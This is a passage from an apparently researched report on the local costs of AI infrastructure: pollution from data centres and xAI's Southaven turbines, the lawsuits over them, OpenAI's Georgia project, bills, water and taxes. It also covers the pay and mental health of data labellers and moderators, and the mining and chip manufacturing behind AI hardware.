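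"Modest" seems fair for the country as a whole. The World Health Organization attributes about 94,000 US deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, and 1,262 deaths would be a little over 1% of that. The high-growth scenario works out at about 2.2 deaths per terawatt-hour. At that rate, a billion median Gemini prompts a day would cause about one death every five years, and a site drawing one gigawatt all year would cause about 19 deaths a year. These are national averages, so the rate for a real site could be much higher or lower.

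The economist Nicholas Muller separately estimated the damage from data centres at $25 billion a year. Fortune (2026) presents this as a health cost, but according to TechRadar's *Prompts now, pollutants later*, Muller also counted damage from greenhouse gases. His estimate therefore can't confirm the figure of $20.9 billion, which covers only air pollution. Muller attributed $3.7 billion of the damage to AI and the rest to other uses of data centres.

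### Seven times the average

In the worst-affected counties, the health cost per household is about seven times the national average and 200 times the figure in the least affected county. If those ratios held in the high-growth scenario, the annual cost per household would range from about $5 in the least affected county to about $1,000 in the worst-affected ones.

Many of the worst-affected counties have no large data centres. Several are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to data centres in Virginia. People in West Virginia breathe the smoke from these plants, while the property tax from the data centres goes to Virginia's counties. California has many data centres, but its households bear some of the lowest costs in the country because its power stations are cleaner.

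Han and colleagues also report that the ten counties with the highest cost per household from 2019 to 2023 all had median incomes below the national median. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than the West Virginia example. Most US counties are below the national median, because richer counties tend to have more people, so ten counties chosen at random could quite easily all fall below it.

The health cost of training a single model also depends on where it is trained. Han and colleagues calculated that training a model with as much electricity as Meta's Llama 3.1 used would have a health cost of $0.23 million in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.5 million in Altoona, Iowa, where it would exceed the cost of the electricity. Carbon emissions are not a reliable guide to this difference. Across 114 US grid regions, they found only a weak correlation (0.29) between the carbon emissions and the health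 cost of an extra unit of electricity, because the health cost depends on who lives downwind. A developer that published only its carbon emissions could therefore reduce them while making more people ill.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented local case involves xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't supply enough power quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them without a permit. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 turbines, although xAI had applied to keep only 15. The county health department gave xAI a permit for the 15 that July.

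Memphis tested the air on two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The law centre objected that the city had not tested for ozone, which forms in sunlight from gases such as those in turbine exhaust. Two days of readings are also weak evidence because the plume moves with the wind.

For its next data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company started with 18 turbines in summer 2025 and had 57 by the following June. By July 2026 the turbines could produce about 1.8 gigawatts, more than the largest US nuclear reactor.

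The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality let xAI run turbines without an air permit. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*, the department reasoned that the turbines were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year. But that limit applies to each turbine separately. Under the state's latest order, most of the dirtier turbines can stay until some time between March and July 2027. By then, turbines will have been running at the site for nearly two years.

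xAI is also building a permanent gas plant on the same land. That plant does have a permit, which requires continuous monitoring of its nitrogen oxides and a control called selective catalytic reduction (SCR). SCR uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The state requires neither for the mobile turbines, although 14 of them have SCR anyway.

### Measuring the plume from space

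The nearest official monitors for nitrogen dioxide are 25 and 28 kilometres from the turbines, too far to detect the plume. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, instead used two satellites to measure the nitrogen dioxide in the air column within 5 kilometres of the turbines. They subtracted the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away, then compared each hour in 2026 with the same hour and date in the two previous years.

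From April to July 2026, the gap grew by about half the amount of nitrogen dioxide normally found over the site. In August and September, it grew by more than twice that amount. Qiang and colleagues scored 656 urban locations across the US by how unusual their change was, given their past variation. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82.

The team checked several other sources that could have caused the increase. Two existing power stations in the area would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to account for it, and construction at the site before the turbines arrived had produced no such change. The pollution also rose as xAI added turbines, extended downwind of them, and built up on calm days, as it would if the source were nearby. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the turbines are responsible.

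The study is weaker evidence about what people breathe. A satellite measures all the gas between the ground and the upper troposphere, so the study can't establish whether the air at street level broke the legal limit. A few air monitors in the right neighbourhoods would show whether it did.

About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, whose officials had no part in approving the turbines. About 76% of the residents are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. The surrounding counties are 52% Black on the Tennessee side and 33% Black on the Mississippi side, with poverty rates of 18% and 10%. These figures don't show why xAI chose the site. Companies look for industrial land near gas pipelines and power lines, and in American cities such land is often close to poor Black neighbourhoods because of much older decisions about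 housing and zoning. People in the environmental justice movement would say that the unfairness usually comes about this way and doesn't require anyone to intend it.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, at a cost of $49 million. A second model gives 6.0, and using a more recent study of the risk from fine particles raises the main estimate to 8.5. All these figures cover only harm from the particles that form from nitrogen oxides. They leave out ozone, the soot that the turbines emit directly, and childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide itself.

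Most of these deaths would occur outside the neighbourhoods beneath the plume, because the particles take hours to form and the wind carries them away. Only half would occur within about 150 kilometres. Mississippi would have 18% of them, Tennessee 35% and other states 47%. South Memphis residents have good reason to complain about nitrogen dioxide, but a map of their exposure would leave out most of the estimated deaths.

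xAI could take some comfort from another result. Per unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage as those from the regional grid. But when the team added sulphur dioxide and soot, the turbines did about as much total damage as the grid, because the grid still burns coal. If xAI had been able to plug into the grid instead, the estimated number of deaths might have been similar, though they would have been in different places. With SCR on every turbine, xAI's own power would be cleaner than the grid's, and the deaths from its nitrogen oxides would fall by 88%.

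Whether SCR is worth the money depends on whose deaths count and for how long:

| Benefits counted for a new turbine | Health benefit per dollar spent on SCR |
|---|---|
| All states, one year | $0.18 |
| Mississippi only, 30 years | $0.27–0.29 |
| All states, 30 years | $1.49–1.62 |

The turbines' exhaust crosses state lines from the first day, and the turbines can go on to other sites for decades. A Mississippi official who considered only Mississippians, or only the year in which a turbine had permission to stay, would reject the equipment on these numbers. The choice of accounting boundary, which can also make a prompt's footprint look large or small, therefore determines whether a control that would save lives looks worth the money. The current deadlines will also raise the average emissions of the remaining turbines by about 16%, because permission for the turbines with SCR runs out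 at the end of 2026, while many without it can stay.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private citizens to sue polluters when regulators don't act. The NAACP argues that Mississippi had no power to exempt the turbines from needing permits. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available pollution controls and impose fines.

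Earthjustice, one of the organisations representing the NAACP, reports in *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution* that there are homes within a mile of the turbines and six schools within two miles. It also profiles Robert Tipton, a local minister and NAACP branch president who has to avoid smoke and fumes because of an illness.

Supporters of the two sides quote very different emissions figures. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged total of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, whereas Qiang and colleagues estimate about 1,900 tonnes. Lawyers in such cases usually give what a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year, because US law uses that figure to decide whether the plant needs a major permit. The lower figure reflects how much the turbines probably ran, so it is better for estimating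 harm.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP lacked standing, meaning that it hadn't shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. As IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports, it also argued that the state had already classed the turbines as exempt. Mississippi supported xAI, and Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*, describes its argument that the suit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment.

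The US Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over air pollution in Southaven. Mississippi Free Press' *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit* quotes the department's claim that the NAACP was threatening "American national, economic, and energy security". A Pentagon official told the court that Grok had helped US forces choose and strike targets in Iran.

xAI's reliance on the state's letter deserves some sympathy. A company that asks its regulator whether it needs a permit, and gets a written no, has a fair complaint if a court later fines it. That is a good argument for a small fine, but it doesn't make the exhaust any cleaner or give xAI a reason to keep running without controls. The security argument has a similar gap. Even if the armed forces need Grok, they don't need turbines without catalysts, and some of xAI's own mobile units show that it can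 fit them.

Judge Debra Brown first let the Justice Department take part in the case but rejected its claim that it could end the case by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October 2026, she refused to dismiss the suit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved clean air plan. She also found that the plaintiffs had standing and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional.

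The ruling removed xAI's main explanation for not having a permit, but it did not decide whether xAI broke the law. It may also matter beyond Mississippi, since any developer that planned to use trailer-mounted turbines to avoid a permit now has a reason to reconsider.

### A county in Georgia

The dispute in Effingham County, Georgia, is about how officials approved an OpenAI data centre that has yet to draw any power. According to The Current's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026), officials had negotiated the deal in secret. Larry Holloway, a retired paper mill worker, told the outlet, "That's not how democracy is supposed to work." OpenAI announced the data centre, called Project Camellia, in July 2026. The company is buying 3.2 gigawatts for it from Georgia Power, in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure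 with the Effingham County community* (2026).

According to Tim Callanan, the county manager, his government plays only a small part in deciding what gets built at the industrial park. But Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input* points out that in 2025 the county's commissioners voted to add data centres to the uses allowed on industrial land, so OpenAI didn't need a rezoning, which would have given residents a chance to object.

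Three residents sued the county on 2 September 2026 over a later zoning ordinance. They claim that the county skipped a public hearing, according to *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center* (Lee, 2026). Later that month, residents and environmental advocates sued the county's industrial development authority under the state's open-government laws, and in October they asked the judge to cancel the land deal without a trial.

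Both suits are against public bodies, because the residents object to how officials used public power. If the residents win, the county may have to hold a hearing or the authority may have to negotiate the sale again in public, but either could then approve the same data centre. A fair procedure is worth having even if the result stays the same, but it won't by itself protect residents' health or water supply. The Southaven plaintiffs, by contrast, want xAI to change what it emits into the air.

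In November, three residents sued OpenAI itself. The Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* reports that they accuse the company and local officials of fraud and civil racketeering, and want financial damages. The earlier suits look more likely to succeed, because racketeering requires proof of a pattern of crimes, which is much harder to establish than a missing public hearing.

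### Household electricity bills

A large new customer can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. A utility has to pay for its existing wires and power stations however much electricity it sells, so when it sells more, each customer's share of those costs can fall. But if the utility has to build new lines and power stations, or if power becomes scarce, everyone may pay more.

The evidence supports both effects. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, US states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have smaller price rises, because the growth helped to spread fixed costs. Over the same years, storms, wildfires and the replacement of old equipment did more than demand growth to raise prices in many states.

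PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power stations for being available in future years. Its independent monitor calculated that current and expected data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26. Utilities pass most such costs on to their customers, including households that have never used a chatbot.

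Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its legislative audit commission reported in December 2024 that they were paying their fair share of the utilities' costs at the time. The commission also projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040, before inflation. Both findings can be true if the grid had some spare capacity until recently and is now running out of it. If so, studies of the years before 2024 are a poor guide to how 3.2 gigawatts will affect Georgia. The same increase is a heavier burden on poor households, which spend a larger share of their income on electricity.

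### Local water

The effects of water use are even harder to judge from a national total, because they depend on how much the local river or aquifer can spare. The Virginia commission found that most of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after the city went to court to keep a newspaper from getting the figures.

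Officials in Effingham County have proposed a $320 million water treatment plant. They describe it as a way to support future growth, according to the Effingham Herald's *Hundreds Pack OpenAI Data Center Meeting in Effingham*. Households would be subsidising the data centre if it used much of the plant's capacity while they paid most of the plant's cost through their water bills.

A data centre operator can save water by using more electricity. If that electricity comes from coal or gas, this reduces demand on the town's water supply but exposes people downwind of the power station to more pollution. Those people probably live in another county and won't be at the public meeting about the data centre.

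### Taxes and jobs

Host communities do get tax revenue in return. The Virginia commission found that data centres provided up to 31% of local government revenue in the five localities where the industry was well established. That money can pay for schools or allow lower taxes on homes. Lee reports that the $20 billion project in Georgia would make OpenAI the county's largest taxpayer, although the company will get tax reductions during construction, according to The Current.

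Most of the jobs are temporary. The commission estimated that a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. At least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year through tax breaks to attract data centres, according to Environmental Protection Network, and many don't fully disclose them.

A data-centre deal may still be good for a county such as Effingham, but the county that signs it gets most of the tax, while the harms spread much further. Memphis at least hosts xAI's data centres and can tax them. The states beyond Tennessee and Mississippi, which account for nearly half of the estimated deaths from the Southaven turbines, get nothing from the xAI deal and had no vote on it.

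### Promises to pay

Several developers responded to public anger in 2026 by promising to cover their costs. In January, Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres and would not ask towns for property tax reductions. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover the price increases their demand causes. OpenAI has promised its Georgia project will not raise residents' electricity rates.

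A developer's promise not to raise household electricity prices is much harder to check than its payment for a grid connection, which appears on a utility bill. Checking the promise means working out what households would have paid if nobody had built the data centre, and fuel prices, storms and other new customers also change bills. A developer could sincerely believe it had kept its promise while its neighbours' bills went up every year. Contracts can help by requiring a developer to pay for the capacity it ordered even if it uses less. Otherwise, if demand for AI falls, other customers may have to keep paying for power stations that the utility built to meet that demand.

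These promises also leave out most of the harm to health. The Environmental Protection Network points out that a rule requiring data centres to pay for their electricity does not address the pollution from generating it. None of the three companies has promised to pay for asthma treatment in West Virginia, and a promise to cover grid costs would not have required xAI to fit catalysts to its turbines.

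Nobody can properly test OpenAI's promise to Georgia before 2028, when the first electricity is due. The state's utility regulator could prepare by publishing a forecast now of what household bills would be without the project, before anyone knows whose argument it will support.

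## The people who label data and moderate content

A developer can change the conditions of data work more easily than the emissions of a distant power station, because it decides what the workers look at and how quickly, even when another company employs them. Most of the good research covers social media moderators, so it applies to AI training only as far as the material and conditions are similar, which they often are. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, have done both kinds of work.

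### From boxes around pedestrians to legal problems

In the simplest data work, workers draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph so that a model can learn to recognise people. For a chatbot, they write sample answers or choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. As models improve, fewer people can tell when an answer is wrong, so developers now also pay programmers, lawyers and doctors to write hard problems and the marking schemes for them. Mercor, a US company that recruits such experts, said in 2025 that they earned more than $85 an hour on average.

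The platform or outsourcing firm that a developer pays may hire staff, use freelancers or subcontract some of the work. Each contract binds only the two parties that sign it, so a worker may never learn which model the labels are for. But the outsourcing firm has limited independence. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) points out that the client controls the specifications and how long the work lasts.

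### Safety filters depend on people who read the worst material

To build a filter, a developer collects examples of harmful text and pays people to sort them into categories such as hate speech and sexual abuse. It then trains a small model to predict these categories and uses it to screen training data and the chatbot's answers. Refusal training also requires people to write dangerous requests and judge the replies.

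OpenAI used Sama's workers in Kenya to build a filter of this kind before it released ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text that included descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its buildings, managers and other costs.

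Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They pretend to be malicious users, coax the model into producing something vile, record the output and start again. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this may be harmful in ways that viewing such material isn't, because the tester helps to create it. They cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but also a study by Anthropic whose red-teamers felt positive about the work. Some of their other evidence comes from soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, but the comparison is loose because people in those jobs harm living beings. Nobody has measured how common these injuries are among red-teamers.

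AI models now do a growing share of the labelling and adversarial testing, which should reduce how much people have to read. But people still check the difficult cases, and some of those will be the most disturbing. A low rate of harmful answers in a system card therefore depends partly on human work that developers rarely report.

### Four times the minimum wage, less than the average

For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. They sent a short questionnaire through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI, though some may have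 meant they worked on its projects through an outsourcing firm.

Sama has said that it offered moderators four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support, according to the Associated Press (2026). Meta, its client, said that it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard. Two Sama moderators whose documents Tighanimine and colleagues obtained earned 40,000 shillings a month plus a 20,000 shilling allowance, about $460 in total. Nairobi's minimum wage for a general labourer was about 15,200 shillings from 2022 to 2024, so Sama's claim about pay seems accurate for these two. They still earned less than the national average, although that figure probably describes formal jobs, and many Kenyans earn less in informal ones.

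Those documents were hard to get. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five former moderators, three in Kenya and two in Nigeria, use European data protection law, which lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. The law applied because Sama and the other employer, Teleperformance, both have offices in the EU. The five workers are leaders or members of the African Content Moderators Union and co-wrote the paper. The paper can't show what is typical, but the contracts are better evidence than anyone's recollection because the companies supplied them.

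Four of the five workers received a contract or appointment letter, but none of these documents mentioned traumatic material or psychological risk. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer service representative", and the recruiter said the job was only translation. One Sama worker's contract came with a description of the work, which referred to helping "our community" but didn't include the words "content moderation".

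The contracts also gave the workers little security. One lasted three months. Sama renewed another for a year at a time, then for one week, then for three months. Sama's two confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, and lasted five years after the job ended. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, gave Sama 5 points out of 10 in 2023, after the company changed 24 policies, and 3 in its next assessment.

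Even a permanent contract offers little protection if the client leaves. In April 2026 Meta ended its contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 redundancies, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) gives the notice period as six days. Some of the workers had been labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses to train its AI. Less than two months earlier, they had told Swedish newspapers that the footage showed people having sex and using the toilet. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish why Meta left.

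### How common is psychological injury?

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is the survey least likely to exaggerate the problem. It covered 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, so its results depend much less on who chose to reply. For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues studied two groups and gave the smaller one clinical interviews as well as questionnaires. Neither team recruited participants through a union or a campaign.

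| Study | People | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators, most of them in Asia | Anonymous questionnaire | 24% had moderate to severe distress |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international group | 166 moderators, recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | Online questionnaire | 26% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 48% for depression |
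| Gauthier and colleagues, US group | 19 moderators and 26 data labellers or technical support workers near Seattle | Questionnaires and clinical interviews | 3 moderators and none of the others had a current mood disorder |

The interviews suggest that the questionnaires overstate how many moderators have PTSD. Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one of them with current PTSD. Nineteen people are too few to calculate a correction, but it would be wrong to say that a quarter of moderators have the disorder. The interviewers did find more severe PTSD symptoms among the moderators than in the comparison group. Eleven of the 19 moderators had also had major depression at some point, compared with 7 of the 26 people in that group.

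It is harder to establish whether the work causes the distress. Nobody assessed these people before they took the job, and some may already have been unwell. But the worst affected may have quit before the researchers arrived, which would make the job look safer than it is. The best evidence that the material contributes to distress comes from comparing moderators at the same company. Spence and DeMarco found that those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, after accounting for age, sex, location and time in the job. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours of exposure, perhaps because few of their moderators spent more than about four hours a day on such content.

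Counselling may help less than employers suggest. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. Perhaps distressed people worry more, but workers are unlikely to confide in a counsellor they suspect of reporting to their manager.

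Exposure to graphic content seems to be greater in Kenya. Sixty of Wilson and colleagues' 134 respondents (45%) saw it every day, compared with 29% of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey. The 60 respondents were not paid more for this exposure.

### Lawsuits in Kenya, Ghana and the United States

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* case summary puts his pay at about $2.20 an hour and describes his claim that job adverts did not warn of the extreme content. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta closed the Sama operation. They say Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

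Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* traces how Meta lost that argument in the labour court and again in the Court of Appeal in September 2024. One judge called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in its software. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the appeal judges did rule in Meta's favour on one point, setting aside orders about working conditions because the lower court had issued final orders at a preliminary stage.

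Meta and Sama then went to the Supreme Court, but the labour court refused to wait for the outcome, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed*. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the labour court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify in the combined cases. The moderators want $1.6 billion and accuse the companies of forced labour and human trafficking, among other things. These rulings decide only where the moderators can sue Meta and do not address whether it wronged them.

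In December 2024, the moderators' side filed reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, who had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators. A doctor's examination is better than a questionnaire, but these were claimants who had volunteered for assessment, so the rate of PTSD among them is weak evidence about other moderators.

A newer Kenyan case is closer to AI development. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a suit for about $28 million over work that included training Meta's AI on footage from its smart glasses. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, demanded compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

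In April 2025, lawyers said they were preparing cases for moderators whom Majorel had hired in Accra, Ghana, to work on Meta's platforms. Foxglove, a British non-profit that also supports the Kenyan claimants, was helping them.

Facebook settled the main US case in 2020, agreeing to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators, each of whom was due at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. YouTube later settled a similar claim for $4.3 million. In January 2025, contractors for the data company Scale AI sued it in California, alleging that violent and sexual material had injured them while they helped train AI models. Their case would more directly test the duties owed to people who train chatbots.

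### Can a well-paid job be exploitation?

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defined exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argued that the victim can consent to it and even gain from it. Suppose a driver is stuck in a blizzard and the only tow truck for miles charges $2,000 for a job that normally costs $100. The driver is better off paying than freezing, but the price is still unfair. Data workers could likewise gain from their jobs and still be exploited by developers or contractors.

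The moderators near Seattle are a harder case than those in Nairobi. Fifty-eight per cent of them earned at least $90,000 a year, which is well above the US average, though less unusual in Seattle. Even if the job caused some of their depression, that wouldn't be enough to call it exploitation, since firefighters also suffer trauma at work. If the moderators knew the risk, could afford to leave and had an employer that took reasonable precautions, the job was dangerous but its terms were fair. A high salary wouldn't make the terms fair if the employer hid a serious risk.

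Workers who understand a hazard and have other options usually want extra pay for accepting it. The Seattle moderators earned about the same as the labellers and support staff, and Wilson and colleagues found no extra pay for exposure in Kenya either. The workers may not have known about the hazard, may have been unable to bargain over it, or may not have thought moderation was worse than the alternatives. Of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had come from customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing.

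That result supports the main defence of data work, which is that people choose it because it is better than their other options. Even if the 1,108 people whom Sama laid off escaped exploitation, that did not help them pay rent. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who has defended sweatshops on similar grounds, argues that it is odd to blame a company that offers poor people a bad job more than one that offers them nothing. Pressure on companies can also harm the workers it is meant to help. Meta closed its first Nairobi moderation centre less than a year after Motaung sued, and more than 200 people lost their jobs.

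But accepting a job shows only that it looked better than the alternatives, given what the applicant knew. Someone who expects to translate text hasn't chosen to watch child abuse. They could quit after finding out, but by then they may have turned down other work or moved from another country on a permit tied to the job. The confidentiality agreements make this worse, because the people who could best warn the next applicants have promised to keep quiet for five years. Short contracts also make complaining risky, since the employer can decline to renew them.

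Defenders have a better case on pay than on disclosure. If wages rise, a developer may move the work to a cheaper country or give it to a model. But OpenAI's contract with Sama could probably have allowed for somewhat higher wages, since another $2 an hour for the workers would have added 16% to the price. Warning applicants about the material costs almost nothing, so it is hard to argue that disclosure would eliminate the jobs.

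On this evidence, the Seattle jobs look more like dangerous work than exploitation, although nobody has published what those moderators knew when they signed. The Nairobi contracts come much closer to exploitation, mainly because they did not mention the hazard and made it hard for workers to warn others.

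## Mining, discarded hardware and the charge of violence

Some critics of AI call the mines, chip factories and scrapyards behind the models violent, not just exploitative, even where nobody is attacking anyone. Whether that charge makes sense depends on what counts as violence, and whether it applies to AI also depends on how much of the harm AI causes.

### Violence without an attacker

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research, proposed that violence is whatever keeps people's physical and mental condition below what it could be. He thought that if violence meant only one person deliberately injuring another, as people usually think, some terrible societies would count as peaceful.

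A harm counts as violence only if people could have avoided it with the knowledge and resources of their time. Death from tuberculosis probably wasn't violence in the eighteenth century, when nobody knew how to cure the disease, but it is today because medicine can cure it.

Galtung calls violence direct, or personal, when somebody commits it, and structural when nobody commits it and it comes from the way a society works. A husband who beats his wife commits direct violence, but it is structural violence when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance.

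Galtung defines violence only by its consequences, so even direct violence can be accidental. He argues that an ethics concerned with intended harm risks "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose", though he thinks attending only to structures would be just as wrong.

Rob Nixon, a literary scholar, found Galtung's idea of structural violence too static, because a toxic leak can keep killing people long after the company has closed and news coverage has ended. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), he defined slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". His examples include toxic waste, deforestation, climate change and the radiation that wars leave behind.

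Exhaust from xAI's turbines in Southaven could count as slow violence, but the turbines have a known owner, so the exhaust isn't structural violence in Galtung's strict sense.

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, calls it an extractive industry in *Atlas of AI* (2021) because it takes minerals, labour and data. She describes a lithium mine in Nevada and a lake of toxic mud near Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, where factories process rare earths. The lake fits Nixon's definition well because the damage builds up over decades and most people who use the metals never see it. In 2018 the artist Mimi Onuoha used the phrase "algorithmic violence", which is closer to Galtung's idea, for automated systems that prevent people from meeting their basic needs. The phrase mainly concerns the effects of automated decisions rather than the materials in hardware.

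Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues make a similar complaint in milder terms in *Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories. They argue that governments' focus on speculative catastrophes has drawn attention away from present harms, including the unjust extraction of labour and natural resources.

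### Metals and mines

Sophia Falk and colleagues (2025) dissolved an Nvidia A100, a chip that developers used widely until a few years ago, and found 32 elements in it, mostly copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel. They estimated that training GPT-4 used up the equivalent of the full working lives of 1,174 to 8,800 such chips, which meant extracting and eventually discarding up to 7 tonnes of toxic elements. If all 7 tonnes were copper from ore containing 0.6% copper, miners would have had to dig up about 1,200 tonnes of ore. That is a lot of rock for one model, but 7 tonnes is a tiny fraction of the roughly 23 million tonnes of copper that the world's mines produce each year.

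The best industry-wide figures come from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. It projects that data centres in 2030 will need copper and silicon equal to about 2% of current world use, rare earths equal to more than 3%, and gallium equal to 11%. These figures cover all data centres, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of AI's share.

Some of the worst harm occurs in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. UNICEF estimated that about 40,000 children worked in mines across the south of the country in 2014, many of them in cobalt mines. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops. Many backup batteries in data centres are lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate, which contain no cobalt. AI's share of cobalt use is unknown and probably very small, so cobalt mining is a poor example of the harm done by chatbots.

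Tantalum has a closer connection to AI because manufacturers use it in capacitors, small components that steady the current on circuit boards, including those in servers. AI's share of tantalum use is also unknown. Congo mines about 40% of the world's supply. An armed group called M23 took the mining area around Rubaya in April 2024, and UN investigators estimated that it earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade in tantalum ore. M23's attacks are direct violence, but they depend on a trade that no single buyer controls. Galtung expected direct and structural violence to occur together. GSDRC's summary of his article *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* includes his point that structural violence often rests on a threat of personal violence.

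### Chip factories

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the leading AI chips, used about 100 million cubic metres of water in 2023. During the 2021 drought, Taiwan's government stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares of farmland and compensated the farmers. Chip factories also had to save water, but they kept running. This was a clear case of officials deciding who would bear a shortage, although few of the chips made that year were for AI.

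TSMC said that AI processors brought in about 15% of its revenue in 2024. Greenpeace East Asia estimated that making AI chips used 984 gigawatt-hours of electricity that year, up from 218 the year before. That equals about 4% of TSMC's electricity use, though memory makers in South Korea used part of it. AI chips are expensive, so their share of revenue probably overstates their share of the factory's resources. Applying 4% and 15% to the 2023 water figure gives a rough range of 4 to 15 million cubic metres for AI, which has probably grown a good deal since.

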